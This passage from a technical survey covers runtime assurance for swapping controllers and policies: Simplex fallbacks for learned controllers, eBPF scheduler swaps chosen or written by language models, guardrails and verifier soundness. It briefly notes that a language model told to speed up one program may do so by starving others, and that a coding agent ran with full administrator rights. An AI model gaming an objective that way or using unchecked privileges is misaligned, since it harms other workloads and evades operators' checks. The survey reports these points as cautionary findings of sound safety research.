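A third rule is to accept a set that has no validator only if a named person has signed a statement that no set-level check is needed. The empty validate function that Lau suggested is a simple version of this. It does nothing when it runs, but somebody has to write it, and kernel patches carry their authors' names. Patches also go through review, where a person can distinguish an empty validator from a thorough one, which the kernel can't do.

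An exemption separates a decision from an oversight. When a validate entry is simply missing, nobody can tell whether the developers thought about the question. Whether this reduces the number of faults depends on how carefully people sign. In the invented example, suppose that signing makes engineers look at the 300 updates closely enough to find half of the six faulty ones, and that they eventually approve all the good ones:

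| Rule | Faulty updates installed | Good updates blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Accept by default | 7.4 | 0 |
| Refuse by default | 1.4 | 294 |
| Accept with an exemption, if signers find half the faults | 4.4 | 0 |
| Write a validator for every update | 2.0 | 0 |

If people sign exemptions without reviewing them, the third row becomes the same as the first. This is a danger when an exemption is the quickest way past an error message, and a developer could easily copy an empty function from another component. The last row shows why exemptions shouldn't replace validators that someone could reasonably write. A system that refuses by default installs fewer faults than one that validates everything, but only because it never installs 30% of the updates.

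The rule is sound only if every signed statement is true and the validators are sound. A digital signature can prove who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. A useful exemption should therefore give a reason that others can check. For the robot, the reason might be that the set contains only weights, that the decision module reads none of the files in it, and that the module and fallback are unchanged. A program could check most of this automatically, and it would then be a small validator.

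Exemptions can also go out of date. Suppose a component's functions are all optional, and its developers have correctly stated that every combination is valid. If they later add two functions that work only as a pair, that statement becomes false. The exemption should specify the version of the interface it covers, so that the system stops applying it when the interface changes.

The timing of the exemption request also matters. If it first comes up during an update, the decision may fall to an operator in the middle of an emergency, who has a strong incentive to sign quickly. Linux's old requirement applied to a component's developers the first time they tried to use a link. Lau said they would have to meet it only once, and the people who later wrote eBPF programs for that component would never notice it. A robot's designers could similarly require either a validator or an exemption for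 each kind of update before the robot enters service. Very few updates would then arrive with neither.

For those few, engineers could allow a temporary exemption and limit what the robot may do in the meantime. If the cart normally drives at 10 m/s, they might hold it to 2 m/s until someone has checked the update properly. Even if its brakes failed completely, the cart would hit the wall with one twenty-fifth of the energy it would have at full speed. The part that enforces the speed limit has to stay outside the update set, or the unchecked update could remove the limit.

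## Experiments with learned controllers in physical systems

The safety theorem allows any learned controller to run a plant as long as the theorem's premises hold. Experiments can test whether those premises hold on a particular machine and measure how much the fallback reduces speed or accuracy, which the theorem doesn't specify. Most trials keep the same network throughout a run, but a few change its weights while the plant is running, which is closer to a hot swap.

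### Retraining a network while the fallback drives

Neural Simplex, by Phan and colleagues, is an early design that changes the weights during operation. When the fallback takes over, the network stays connected to the sensors, but its commands no longer reach the motors. At every step:

1. The network outputs the command it would have given.
2. The system simulates one time step under that command.
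3. A reward function scores the result. A command that would have left the recoverable set gets a large penalty, and any other command gets a score for progress on the task.
4. The system adds the example to a pool and uses the pool to adjust the network's weights.

The network regains control, with its new weights, when the plant meets a return condition. In one version, control returns if a simulation of the network controlling the plant for a fixed number of steps triggers no takeover. The other version only requires the plant to be far enough from the takeover boundary.

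A simulated rover used the distance version while driving at up to 0.8 m/s among 12 round obstacles. Its fallback braked to a stop, turned to a random safe heading and drove on. At full speed, the fallback took over if the next command would leave the rover less than 0.41 metres from an obstacle. The network got control back when every obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away.

The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the fallback took over in 456 of these runs. The fallback drove for 70,974 steps in total, an average of about 16 seconds per affected run, and each of these steps triggered an update to the network. Phan and colleagues then ran four versions of the network without the fallback, starting each version from the same set of 1,000 positions. They ended a run as soon as the network output a command that would have triggered a takeover.

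| Updates so far | Runs ended by an unrecoverable command | Runs that reached the target | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 865 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 872 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 907 | 50 |
| about 71,000 | 8 | 970 | 22 |

Retraining improved the network more than another 3 million steps of ordinary training did. But progress was uneven, and after 20,000 updates the average reward was lower than at the start and more runs timed out. The final network still needed a fallback in 8 of 1,000 runs.

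The same method worked on a simulated artificial pancreas, a pump that supplies insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin makes blood glucose dangerously low, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, so the fallback turns the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the first network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. Without the fallback, the original network reached an unrecoverable state from all 1,000 test starting states, and the retrained one never did. The paper reports 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers if every step under the fallback triggers an update.

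Both sets of results count unrecoverable states rather than accidents. A rover that is no longer guaranteed to stop in time might still miss the obstacle, so the tests don't show how many collisions the fallback prevented. The decision module also predicted the plant's behavior with the same model that the simulation used, and no real rover or patient would follow that model exactly.

Another test used a simulated inverted pendulum to compare two ways of training a network that will run behind a fallback. In the first, the training program replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and trained the network on the replacement. Networks trained this way output an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. In the second, the program penalised unrecoverable commands instead, and the networks never output one. A network can therefore appear safe throughout training and yet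 depend completely on the fallback, which is a risk if it is later installed on a machine with a weaker fallback.

### Neural networks as the fallback for F-16s

In the F-16 trials by Mehmood and colleagues, the neural networks are in the fallback controller. The main controller is an ordinary autopilot that sends each simulated aircraft straight across a circle, so that they would all meet in the middle. The networks are compressed versions of a collision-avoidance system that used hundreds of gigabytes of tables. That system was designed for encounters between two aircraft, so it could easily fail with more.

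Mehmood and colleagues first let the networks override the autopilot directly. They then required a separation of at least 1,500 feet and used Black-Box Simplex, whose decision module checks a complete plan before storing it.

| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

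Both methods were safe with four aircraft, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off course than necessary. With 15 aircraft, Black-Box Simplex produced a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

Each row describes a single simulated encounter, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it would. Speed could also be a problem for large groups of aircraft. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. At that rate, one processor would need about 16 seconds to simulate a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft, but the system makes a decision every two seconds. Late checks wouldn't endanger the aircraft, but if checks were often late, the aircraft wouldn't reach their destinations.

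### A pendulum and a rover in the laboratory

Real machines have friction, delays and sensor noise that a simulation may leave out. Nesti and colleagues tested neural networks on two real machines. On both, a hypervisor (software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines) separated the network from the monitor and the fallback.

The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven horizontal arm. A small network with 769 parameters had learned in simulation to keep the rod upright. The monitor calculated an index that is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. It switched to the fallback, a linear controller, when the index passed 1 and returned control to the network when the index fell below 0.1. In the run Nesti and colleagues present, the network failed to keep the rod balanced after a push,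 the fallback steadied the rod, and the network resumed control.

This monitor checked where the pendulum was, but not where the next command would take it. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting this. They left the prediction out because computing time was short and the estimated set was much smaller than the true one, and they never saw a command cause a problem. The monitor therefore didn't use the theorem's decision rule. The pendulum's safety depended on a margin wide enough for this network's commands, and a replacement network with harsher commands might exceed it.

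The timing left even less room for a replacement. The system had 4 milliseconds to produce each command, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds. A new network that needed 25 microseconds more would have missed the deadline in that cycle. The monitor checks for late commands, so a missed deadline would probably cause an unnecessary takeover rather than a fall.

The second machine was a rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. Its fallback capped the speed at 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and at 1 m/s closer in. At the shortest distance it stopped the rover, and a person had to approve a restart. Nesti and colleagues chose these distances by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. To test the distances, they pointed the rover at a wall and made the controller output a constant command close to the top speed of 3 m/s, and the rover stopped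 in time. In another run they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the safety stop began within a tenth of a second.

They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's output, which raised the rover's maximum speed from 1 to 2 m/s. The rover weaved more and came closer to the walls, so the fallback limited its speed several times, but it completed the course without a safety stop. The attack resembles a hot swap that installs the wrong output scaling.

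The result is limited evidence of safety. Nesti and colleagues made the safety distances smaller at the sides than in front, because larger ones would have caused constant stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this acceptable partly because the network could never command more than 1 m/s, but the attack removed this restriction. One successful run at 2 m/s doesn't show that the smaller distances are safe without that limit. A speed clamp on the monitor's side of the hypervisor would have kept the limit in place. The study also has no run of the same attack without the fallback, so it doesn't establish that the fallback prevented a collision.

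### An undertrained network on a pavement

Jäger and colleagues give the clearest comparison with and without a fallback. Their simulated delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path, as it would on a pavement 2 metres wide. They trained one network fully and stopped training another early so that it would drive badly. The fallback steers towards a point on the path 1 metre ahead and drives at no more than 0.5 m/s.

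Each controller drove 30 times on a curved track and 30 times on a square one. Including three conventional controllers, this made 480 runs.

| Controller | Largest deviation, curved track | Largest deviation, square track | Average speed, curved track | Average speed, square track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | 0.227 m | 1.375 m | 0.544 m/s | 0.730 m/s |
| Trained network with fallback | 0.192 m | 0.708 m | 0.543 m/s | 0.492 m/s |
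| Undertrained network alone | 2.875 m | 2.753 m | 0.784 m/s | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained network with fallback | 0.589 m | 0.936 m | 0.589 m/s | 0.500 m/s |
| Fallback alone | 0.202 m | 0.539 m | 0.498 m/s | 0.490 m/s |

The fallback kept both networks within 1 metre on both tracks, although the undertrained one strayed almost three times as far without it. The table gives the largest deviation over all runs, so it doesn't show how many of the 30 broke the limit. By the rule of thumb for failure-free tests, 30 successful runs on a track show only that the failure rate there is probably below 10% per run.

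On the square track, adding the safety fallback cut the trained network's speed by a third, leaving it no faster than the fallback alone, with larger deviations. One cause was the rule that the fallback must keep control for at least 12.45 seconds. At 0.5 m/s it covers about 6 metres in that time, and the straight sections were only 7.5 to 10 metres long, so a takeover at one corner lasted for most of the next straight. Regulated pure pursuit, a conventional controller, averaged 0.949 m/s on this track and never strayed more than 0.734 metres, so on these figures there was no reason to use the network there.

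The deviation of 0.936 metres, which occurred within 30 runs on an ordinary square course, also exposed an error in the recoverable set. Jäger and colleagues had estimated the set from 1,190,700 simulations of the fallback, in which no path starting inside it deviated by more than 0.681 metres. They attribute the difference to sharp corners that the simulations hadn't covered. The robot still met the 1-metre requirement, but only because the requirement was looser than the estimate.

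They also ran the undertrained network with the fallback on a real robot, but published a video rather than measurements. The same group's October 2026 follow-up, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, replaces the sampled estimate with mathematical analysis. It first proves that a small region around the path is safe, then adds starting states from which the fallback provably reaches that region. The analysis treats ranges of speeds and curves separately, so that a sharp corner elsewhere on the route doesn't make the robot overcautious on a straight.

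The follow-up uses regulated pure pursuit in the fallback, and its decision module can switch between several verified fallbacks, for example to recover faster. The group reports that the system remained safe in simulation with injected faults and on a physical robot driven by a network trained to imitate another controller. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. If these results hold up, much of the speed lost in the earlier study came from a crude recoverable set and a slow fallback rather than from Simplex itself.

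### Changing the fallback during operation

In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) let the system rewrite its fallback. When the fallback can't recover from some state, a repair program searches for a short sequence of commands that can. This is the Graz group whose simulated racing car enlarges its recoverable set as it drives.

The smallest example is a fallback that has to keep a number between −3 and 8. The system has already proved that the fallback is safe when the number is between −1 and 4. If the number is 6 and rising, the fallback does nothing, and the number passes 8. The repair program finds that the sequence "down, down" brings the number back to 4, where the fallback is proved safe. It adds this sequence to the fallback, which extends the proved range to 6. A second repair extends it to 8.

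A repair leaves the fallback's behaviour unchanged in every state that already has a proof, so the new recoverable set always contains the old one. The system can so install the repair at any moment while the plant is in the old set, whereas installing an ordinary new fallback can leave the plant outside the new recoverable set.

Repairs can be slow in the racing car experiment. Each candidate repair turns the car to one heading, holds it for a while, then turns the car to another. With 12 possible headings for each turn and four durations for the first, there are 576 candidates, and the system has to verify each one it tries. Ten simulated laps took 4 hours on one track and 18 on another. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore recommend making the repairs in a simulator before the car goes into service.

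The main controllers in these simulations weren't learned. The car followed fixed waypoints. In the second simulation, which had two connected water tanks, one controller kept the inlet shut, another kept it open at a high setting, and a third chose settings at random. The fallback had to prevent overflow and refill the second tank when its level fell too low. These crude controllers are a reasonable test of the claim that safety doesn't depend on the main controller, since two of them would continually break the rules without the fallback. The car model is less realistic because the car can change speed instantly, and so stop on the spot. A real car would need new proofs that account for its braking distance.

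### Robots that keep learning

Lui Sha, one of the inventors of Simplex, has also worked on controllers that learn on the physical machine. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) describes a pretrained network, the student, that continues to learn on the real plant. A verified controller, the teacher, takes over when necessary and supplies examples for correcting the student. The aim is to keep the system safe throughout learning, even if the student never performs well. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) covers the same subject for four-legged robots.

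In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) let the student start with no training. They define an inner region by shrinking every safety limit by the same proportion. When the robot reaches the edge of this region, the teacher takes over for a set number of steps. The teacher must keep the robot within the full limits and return it to the inner region before the student resumes. The space between the two boundaries allows for delays in computing, communication and the motors.

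The student learns from two stores of experience, one from its own driving and one from the teacher's. The closer the robot is to the safety limits, the more examples come from the teacher's store. In a batch of five, none might come from the teacher when the robot is at its target, three when a danger index is 0.5, and all five when the index is 1. Dangerous situations are rare in ordinary driving, so without this rule the student would have few chances to learn about them.

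Phan and colleagues, by contrast, advise never training on the fallback's commands, because the network might just imitate a cautious controller. The disagreement may be small, since their failed pendulum networks received the fallback's commands in place of their own mistakes, whereas Mao and colleagues add the teacher's experience to the student's own. Showing which method works better would require testing both on the same robot.

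Mao and colleagues also criticise earlier designs, including Neural Simplex, for assuming that the fallback is safe even though its model of the plant may be badly wrong, for example in freezing rain. Their teacher still relies on a physical model, but the system adjusts that model in real time. They tested the design on a real four-legged robot, a simulated one and a cart balancing a pole. The real robot is important here because its network's weights changed while it moved, so the experiment tested a changing network on physical hardware.

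### How close these trials come to a hot swap

Gradual learning is a special case of replacement in which each update changes the weights slightly and keeps the inputs, outputs and units the same. Installing a separately trained network may change all of these at once.

| Study | Plant | What changed during a run | Most dangerous main controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Simulated | The network's weights | Deliberately undertrained network |
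| Mehmood and colleagues | Simulated | Neither controller | Autopilots on collision courses |
| Nesti and colleagues | Real | Neither controller | Constant command at nearly top speed |
| Jäger and colleagues | Simulated, with a video of a real robot | Neither controller | Deliberately undertrained network |
| Maderbacher and colleagues | Simulated | The recoverable set and the fallback | Random or constant commands |
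| Mao and colleagues | Real and simulated | The network's weights | Network that starts untrained |

The 1995 pendulum demonstration tested hot swapping more directly than the trials with fixed networks, because audience members rewrote the software while it ran. But its controllers were ordinary programs, not neural networks.

Several of these studies deliberately used bad controllers, but an undertrained network's errors are not directed at the weakest point of the safety mechanism. A harder test for the pendulum would use a controller that balances the rod close to the edge of the estimated set and then applies the maximum voltage. This would show whether the missing prediction matters. The theorem already covers such a controller, so the test would check the implementation.

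The experiments examined wrong plant models less than bad networks. Nesti and colleagues varied the pendulum's parameters by 5% in simulation and found no state in the estimated set from which the fallback failed. Jäger and colleagues found an error in their estimate only when the robot exceeded it. Neither result is much evidence of what would happen after a sudden change, such as a robot losing half its grip. A direct test would put the robot on a slippery floor without giving the decision module that information, and record how often the robot still stopped in time at different levels of grip.

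The doubled output on the rover came closest to a faulty update set, but it couldn't affect the monitor, which ran in a separate virtual machine. A more revealing test would change something the network and the monitor share, such as the program on the rover that calculates distances from the laser scanner for both. An error in an update to that program could mislead the monitor too, as the shared speed scaling did on the cart, and the hypervisor wouldn't prevent it.

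## Experiments with policy swaps in operating systems and computing clusters

Researchers can test swaps more freely in software than on a robot, because the worst result is usually a restart. They usually call the replaced component a *policy*, meaning the rules for one kind of decision, such as which processor runs a task. Three recent designs differ in how much can change while the system runs. *AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) lets a language model choose from a fixed library of scheduling policies. *NCCLbpf* (Zheng, 2026) lets operators install new policies for communication between graphics processors (GPUs). *Towards Agentic OS* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents SchedCP, in which a language model can write an entire scheduler.

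| Design | What can change during operation | Checks | Result of a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKTS | The number of the active policy | A verifier checks the library once, before the scheduler starts | A number without a policy selects default behaviour |
| NCCLbpf | The policy program | A verifier checks each new program before the swap | The old policy stays |
| SchedCP | The whole scheduler | A verifier, a search for scheduling faults and a trial run, before each deployment | The model has to revise its code |

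The policies in all three are eBPF programs, not neural networks. The language models run outside the kernel and much less often than the policies do.

### Choosing from a library of verified policies

AKTS is for servers that run language models on GPUs. The CPUs in these servers receive requests and prepare them for the GPU, and also run batch jobs that nobody is waiting for. The scheduler should favour requests during a burst and give batch jobs more time when there are few requests, but a fixed policy can't do both.

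A scheduler makes a decision every few microseconds, and even a small language model needs several milliseconds, so the model only selects the policy:

1. The eBPF verifier checks every policy in the library before the scheduler starts, and the loader puts the policies in numbered slots.
2. About ten times a second, the model reads measurements of the machine's load and outputs a slot number, which an ordinary program writes to kernel memory.
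3. At each scheduling event, a small dispatcher in the kernel reads the number and jumps to the policy in that slot. If there is no policy there, the dispatcher uses Linux's default method of choosing a processor.

Writing the number took 920 nanoseconds at the median, and 99% of 200,000 writes took no more than 950. That is about as fast as changing a single numeric kernel setting. The swap can be this simple because the same sched_ext scheduler stays attached, so the kernel has no waiting tasks to move. But if designers put dispatchers on several of the scheduler's functions, a task could enter a queue under one policy and leave it under another.

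To test an invalid choice, Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh set the number to a slot they had never filled. The dispatcher ran 60,217 times and used the default method every time. All the test programs finished, and the kernel recorded no crashes.

A model with half a billion parameters had to choose between policies 0 and 1, and 16 of its 48 answers were invalid. It sometimes answered 3 and once answered 0.3. The empty-slot test covers an answer of 3, but the program that writes the number has to convert 0.3 to an integer first. If the program drops the fraction, the result is 0, which selects a real policy. That policy has passed the verifier, so the kernel would be no less safe, but the choice would be arbitrary.

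With a stronger prompt, models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters now always gave a valid number, but each gave the same number under high and low load. Each was right in 20 of 40 cases, no better than chance. A server controlled by one of these models would behave as if it had a fixed policy. The experiment used small models because they answer quickly (the smallest took a median of 13.5 milliseconds), so the result doesn't show how a larger, slower model would choose.

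The workload test therefore used an *oracle*, a chooser given the timing of each burst in advance. The server handled eight seconds of light traffic, eight of heavy traffic and eight more of light traffic, while batch programs competed for the same four processor cores. The figures are averages over seven runs.

| | Latency policy only | Throughput policy only | Oracle switching between them |
|---|---|---|---|
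| Median wait for the first output during the burst | 225.8 ms | 358.0 ms | 229.0 ms |
| Requests served during the burst | 1,132 | 738 | 1,129 |
| Batch work, relative to the throughput policy | 91% | 100% | 97% |

Switching at the right moments is worthwhile here, but a real chooser would have to detect the bursts, and Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh describe the oracle's result as an upper bound. They also designed a guard inside the kernel that could reset the number without waiting for the model, but they haven't built it, so for now a valid but wrong number remains until the model or a person corrects it.

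### Replacing a policy while GPUs exchange data

GPUs that train a model together must repeatedly combine their results, and most large training systems use Nvidia's NCCL library to do this. NCCL accepts plugins that choose an algorithm and a number of parallel channels for each exchange. These plugins run as unchecked machine code inside the training job, so a bad pointer can crash it, and operators have to restart the job to change a plugin.

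NCCLbpf runs policies as eBPF programs inside the job and has its own verifier. To replace a policy, it verifies the new program, translates it into machine code and then changes one pointer. This takes about 9.4 milliseconds, but the old policy keeps working until the pointer changes, which takes 1.07 microseconds. Calls already in progress finish under the old policy. If the new program fails verification, the pointer doesn't change. In a test of this process, Zheng made 400,000 consecutive policy calls, and none were lost.

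Different threads may briefly use different policies. Zheng considers this acceptable because each decision is independent of the next. A swap across a whole cluster needs more coordination because GPUs in the same exchange generally have to use the same algorithm. If each GPU has its own process, all the processes have to switch before the same exchange.

Zheng also tested the verifier on 14 programs. It accepted the seven safe ones and rejected the seven unsafe ones, each of which had a different fault, such as an endless loop or a division by zero. One of these faults, a missing null-pointer check, crashed the job when Zheng put it into an ordinary plugin. The verifier can therefore detect standard examples of these faults, but seven hand-picked unsafe programs can't show how often it would miss subtler ones.

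Another program, safe but designed to perform badly, restricted every exchange to a single channel. The verifier accepted it because it broke no memory rules and always finished. Throughput fell by 87–95%, so an exchange took roughly 8 to 20 times as long. Zheng says that the verifier doesn't check whether a program's decisions are good and that operators have to check this themselves.

A bad policy can also look good in a narrow test. With eight GPUs, one of NCCL's algorithms was 27% faster than the default for messages of 8 mebibytes but 17% slower for messages of 8 gibibytes. Someone who tested only the smaller size might install a policy that always chose this algorithm. Zheng's policy uses it only for a middle range of message sizes and otherwise lets NCCL choose.

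### Letting a language model write the scheduler

Before building SchedCP, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked Claude Code, a programming agent, to write a simple scheduler that runs tasks in order of arrival. Only one of three attempts worked, and it took 33 minutes and cost $6. One of the others produced only an outline of the code, and the other produced a program that recorded scheduling events instead of scheduling tasks. The agent also had full administrator rights and could have crashed the machine.

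SchedCP removes those rights. The agent can write what it likes, but a separate component checks each scheduler in three stages:

1. The eBPF verifier checks memory use and termination.
2. A second analysis looks for faults specific to schedulers, such as *starvation*, in which a task never gets to run.
3. The scheduler runs in a small virtual machine, where the system tests its correctness and speed.

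A scheduler that passes gets a signed token for a canary deployment, which is a limited, monitored installation. If performance drops, the system goes back to the previous setup.

This design is the most thorough of the three on paper, but Zheng, Hu and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary, and they report how fast the schedulers were rather than how many bad ones each stage caught. Their largest gains came from choosing and configuring existing schedulers. The Linux kernel compiled 1.79 times as fast, and 99th-percentile latency in a scheduling benchmark improved by a factor of 2.11. The agent's first choice in that benchmark performed poorly, and it needed three rounds of feedback to find a good scheduler. For batch jobs, the agent wrote new code that cut average latency by 20%, which took 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45 per workload.

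Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *MorphSched*, report some of the missing counts for a similar system. In a selection of test cases, their language model made 69 attempts to produce a scheduler. Twelve failed to compile or pass the verifier, 33 passed but missed the performance target, and 24 met it. So 58% of the schedulers that passed the verifier were still not good enough to use. The true share may be higher, because for each case the researchers counted a successful run if they had one.

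MorphSched first measures the workload under Linux's default scheduler. A new scheduler must then reduce the main program's latency to a set fraction of that baseline, while background work keeps at least a set share of its former speed. The second requirement is needed because a model told only to speed up one program may do so by starving the others. A watchdog in sched_ext removes the scheduler in extreme cases of starvation, but milder cases could go unnoticed.

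Suppose 99% of requests finish within 10 milliseconds under the default scheduler, and a background job completes 1,000 units of work a second. The target might be at most 8 milliseconds and at least 850 units. A scheduler that achieves 5 milliseconds but only 400 units fails, and one that achieves 7.5 milliseconds and 900 units passes.

The accepted schedulers improved the main measure in all 120 combinations of machine, program and background load, by 26.5% on average. For services such as web servers, that measure was the latency that 99% of requests stay below. Average latency rose in 9 of the 90 combinations that involved these services, by up to 8.7%. The acceptance rule didn't include average latency, so it couldn't reject a scheduler for raising it. Zhang and colleagues measured each scheduler on the workload it was written for, and the gain might reverse on a different workload.

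### Comparing policies on copies of the system

*pMVX* (Singh, Federmeyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing policies away from the machine that runs the real workload. An operator can see how the current policy performs, but not how another would have performed at the same moment. Trying policies one after another doesn't show this either, because the workload may change in between.

pMVX runs several isolated copies of the operating system on identical virtual hardware. Each copy uses a different scheduler and receives the same workload at the same time. The system records which scheduler did best, along with a numerical description of the workload. Later, it measures the workload on the production machine, looks up the most similar one in its records and switches to the scheduler that won there. A minimum time between switches prevents the machine from changing schedulers constantly.

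In early tests, this improved performance by 20–30% on workloads that depend heavily on scheduling and matched ordinary Linux on the others. Singh and colleagues leave reliable rollback and safety mechanisms, and the overhead of running so many copies, for later work.

Testing a policy on a copy is fairer than testing it on the production machine, and a failure on the copy affects no customers. But because every copy receives the same workload, the test can't show how the policy changes the workload itself. If a faster scheduler makes a website more responsive, its visitors may send more requests, and the test won't include that extra load. The lookup is another weak point, since the most similar workload on record may not be very similar. A cautious version would keep the default scheduler unless it found a close match.

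### Watching decisions after the swap

Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, propose Guardrails, a way for kernel developers to state what a learned policy must achieve and what should happen if it doesn't. A program would translate each statement into a monitor that runs inside the kernel. A guardrail combines a property with one or more actions, and a property consists of triggers and rules:

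- **Triggers** determine when the monitor checks the property. TIMER checks it at regular intervals, and FUNCTION checks it whenever the kernel calls a particular function.
- **Rules** are conditions that should be true, such as a latency of at most 20 milliseconds.
- **Actions** follow a violation. REPORT records what happened, REPLACE switches to another policy, RETRAIN starts training on newer data, and DEPRIORITIZE slows down or stops less important programs.

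The rules can cover a model's inputs, its outputs or the behaviour of the whole system. For example, a monitor could check whether current inputs resemble the training data, whether the model has assigned memory that doesn't exist, or whether a learned cache policy does better than choosing at random. The eBPF verifier checks only a policy's code, so a rule about decision quality adds a check on its results.

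Saxena and colleagues demonstrate the idea on LinnOS, a neural network that predicts whether a solid-state drive will be slow to answer a request. If it predicts a delay, the system sends the request to another drive with the same data. The harmful mistake is a *false submit*, in which the network predicts a fast answer but the drive is slow. The guardrail checks the rate of false submits once a second. If the rate exceeds 5%, the guardrail turns the network off and the system returns to its default behaviour. In the published run, average latency fell after the guardrail turned the network off. This is a single example, with no count of missed or unnecessary interventions.

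Unlike a Simplex decision module, this guardrail acts only after mistakes have occurred. Suppose a server handles 10,000 requests a second and the rate of false submits jumps to 40% just after a check. Up to 4,000 requests could be slow before the next check. A storage system can tolerate this because each mistake causes only a short delay, but the cart's first mistake could be a collision.

The LinnOS rule also has no condition for turning the network back on, so it is latched. Adding return conditions and more guardrails would make the behaviour harder to predict. Saxena and colleagues warn that correcting one violation may cause another, so that the system alternates between them. They also note that a malicious program could repeatedly trigger retraining, and that updating the guardrails without a restart is still an open problem.

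*LDOS*, a SIGOPS article about the wider project that includes Guardrails, explains that monitoring is especially important inside an operating system because nobody sees a scheduler's individual decisions, whereas a person can often recognise a chatbot's wrong answer. The article also notes that no single mechanism can replace arbitrary operating system policies. The REPLACE action therefore depends on engineers having already built a way to swap policies in each part of the system, such as sched_ext for schedulers.

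### When the verifier itself is wrong

AKTS, NCCLbpf and SchedCP all rely on a verifier to keep unsafe code out. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) explains that the kernel's verifier must decide under strict limits on time and memory. It therefore keeps an approximation of a variable's possible values, such as a range from 0 to 9, instead of tracking each one. If a fault in the verifier makes that range too narrow, the verifier may accept a program that reads or writes outside its permitted memory.

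*Fixing Unsoundness in the eBPF Verifier* (2024) describes an automatic check of 16 kernel versions that found 27 previously unknown bugs in how the verifier tracked values. Unrelated patches later fixed them. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) reports that researchers have since proved the verifier's rules for arithmetic and conditional jumps sound in versions up to an early release of Linux 7.1.

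That proof covers only part of the verifier's work. A 2022 vulnerability, for example, came from its pointer rules, which allowed arithmetic on some pointers that might be null. Attackers could use this to read and write kernel memory. Even when the verifier has no such fault, a program that passes can still leak data. *Heimdall* (2026) reports nine bugs in real eBPF programs that the verifier accepts, eight of which the programs' developers have acknowledged and fixed. The worst bug copied about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory to an ordinary program along with each file name. The verifier could confirm that the copy fitted its destination, but could not determine where the file name ended.

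Verifiers can also reject valid programs by mistake. Suppose the kernel's verifier has computed that a number lies between 0 and 15 and, from its individual bits, that it is exactly 15. A branch that requires the number to be at most 10 can never run. Older versions could miss this contradiction, analyze the branch anyway and reject the program for a fault there. Vishwanathan and colleagues trace more than three years of bug reports to problems of this kind. In one incident, Cilium, which manages networking for clusters, rejected valid programs when machines restarted, and an entire Kubernetes cluster lost its connections. Keeping the old policy when a new one fails doesn't help in that case, because a restart removes the old policy too. Vishwanathan and colleagues built a check that detects these contradictions with an average overhead of 1.48%, and Linux has adopted a central part of it.

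Several groups have added checks around the verifier. An extra check can make matters worse if it can get programs accepted as well as reject them.

*KrakenGuard* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks each program before it reaches the kernel's verifier. The tool compares every path through the program with a list of permitted actions, usually in less than 30 seconds. It can also detect when two programs would interfere with each other, and it blocked known attacks that exploit bugs in the verifier. A fault in this extra check can't make the system less safe if the user could have loaded the program without it. But Patel and colleagues also want to let users without special rights load programs through the tool, and then a fault could admit code that Linux would otherwise have refused.

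Sun and Su (2025), in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, apply something like runtime assurance to the verifier's conclusions. If the verifier concludes that an index lies between 0 and 9, their system adds instructions that check the index while the program runs and stop the program if it is outside that range. An error in the verifier's range then doesn't lead to an access outside the permitted memory. This slowed programs by 1.2% on average and reduced the amount of code users must trust by a factor of 4.5.

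Other researchers want the kernel to accept more programs. Suppose a program writes *n* bytes into an 800-byte buffer and then writes at most 800 − *n* bytes after them. The total is never more than 800, but the verifier tracks the two lengths separately, each as a range from 0 to 800. It therefore calculates that the program might write 1,600 bytes, and rejects it. The eBPF Certificate Framework lets an outside program supply a mathematical proof that the access is safe, so the kernel only has to check the proof.

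A faulty proof checker is dangerous because it can overrule a correct rejection. In *Keel*, Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026) found 13 bugs in the framework's checker, including steps that it accepted without checking, and showed that a forged proof could get an unsafe program into the kernel. Their replacement has a machine-checked proof of soundness. In their tests, it rejected the forged proofs, accepted every genuine proof that the old checker accepted, and ran 1.3 times as fast. The guarantee still depends on the kernel's verifier correctly specifying what needs proving and on the C compiler correctly translating the checker.

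Even with a perfect verifier, there could still be faults in the kernel code that compiles each accepted program and provides the functions and shared data the program uses. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) classified vulnerabilities from ten years of kernel fixes, automated bug reports and public security records. The largest group arose while programs were running, often from faults in how the kernel shared objects between threads or released them. The verifier and compiler accounted for fewer. These counts don't measure how serious each fault was, and one fault can appear in several records.

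## What systems in service show about fallbacks and failed updates

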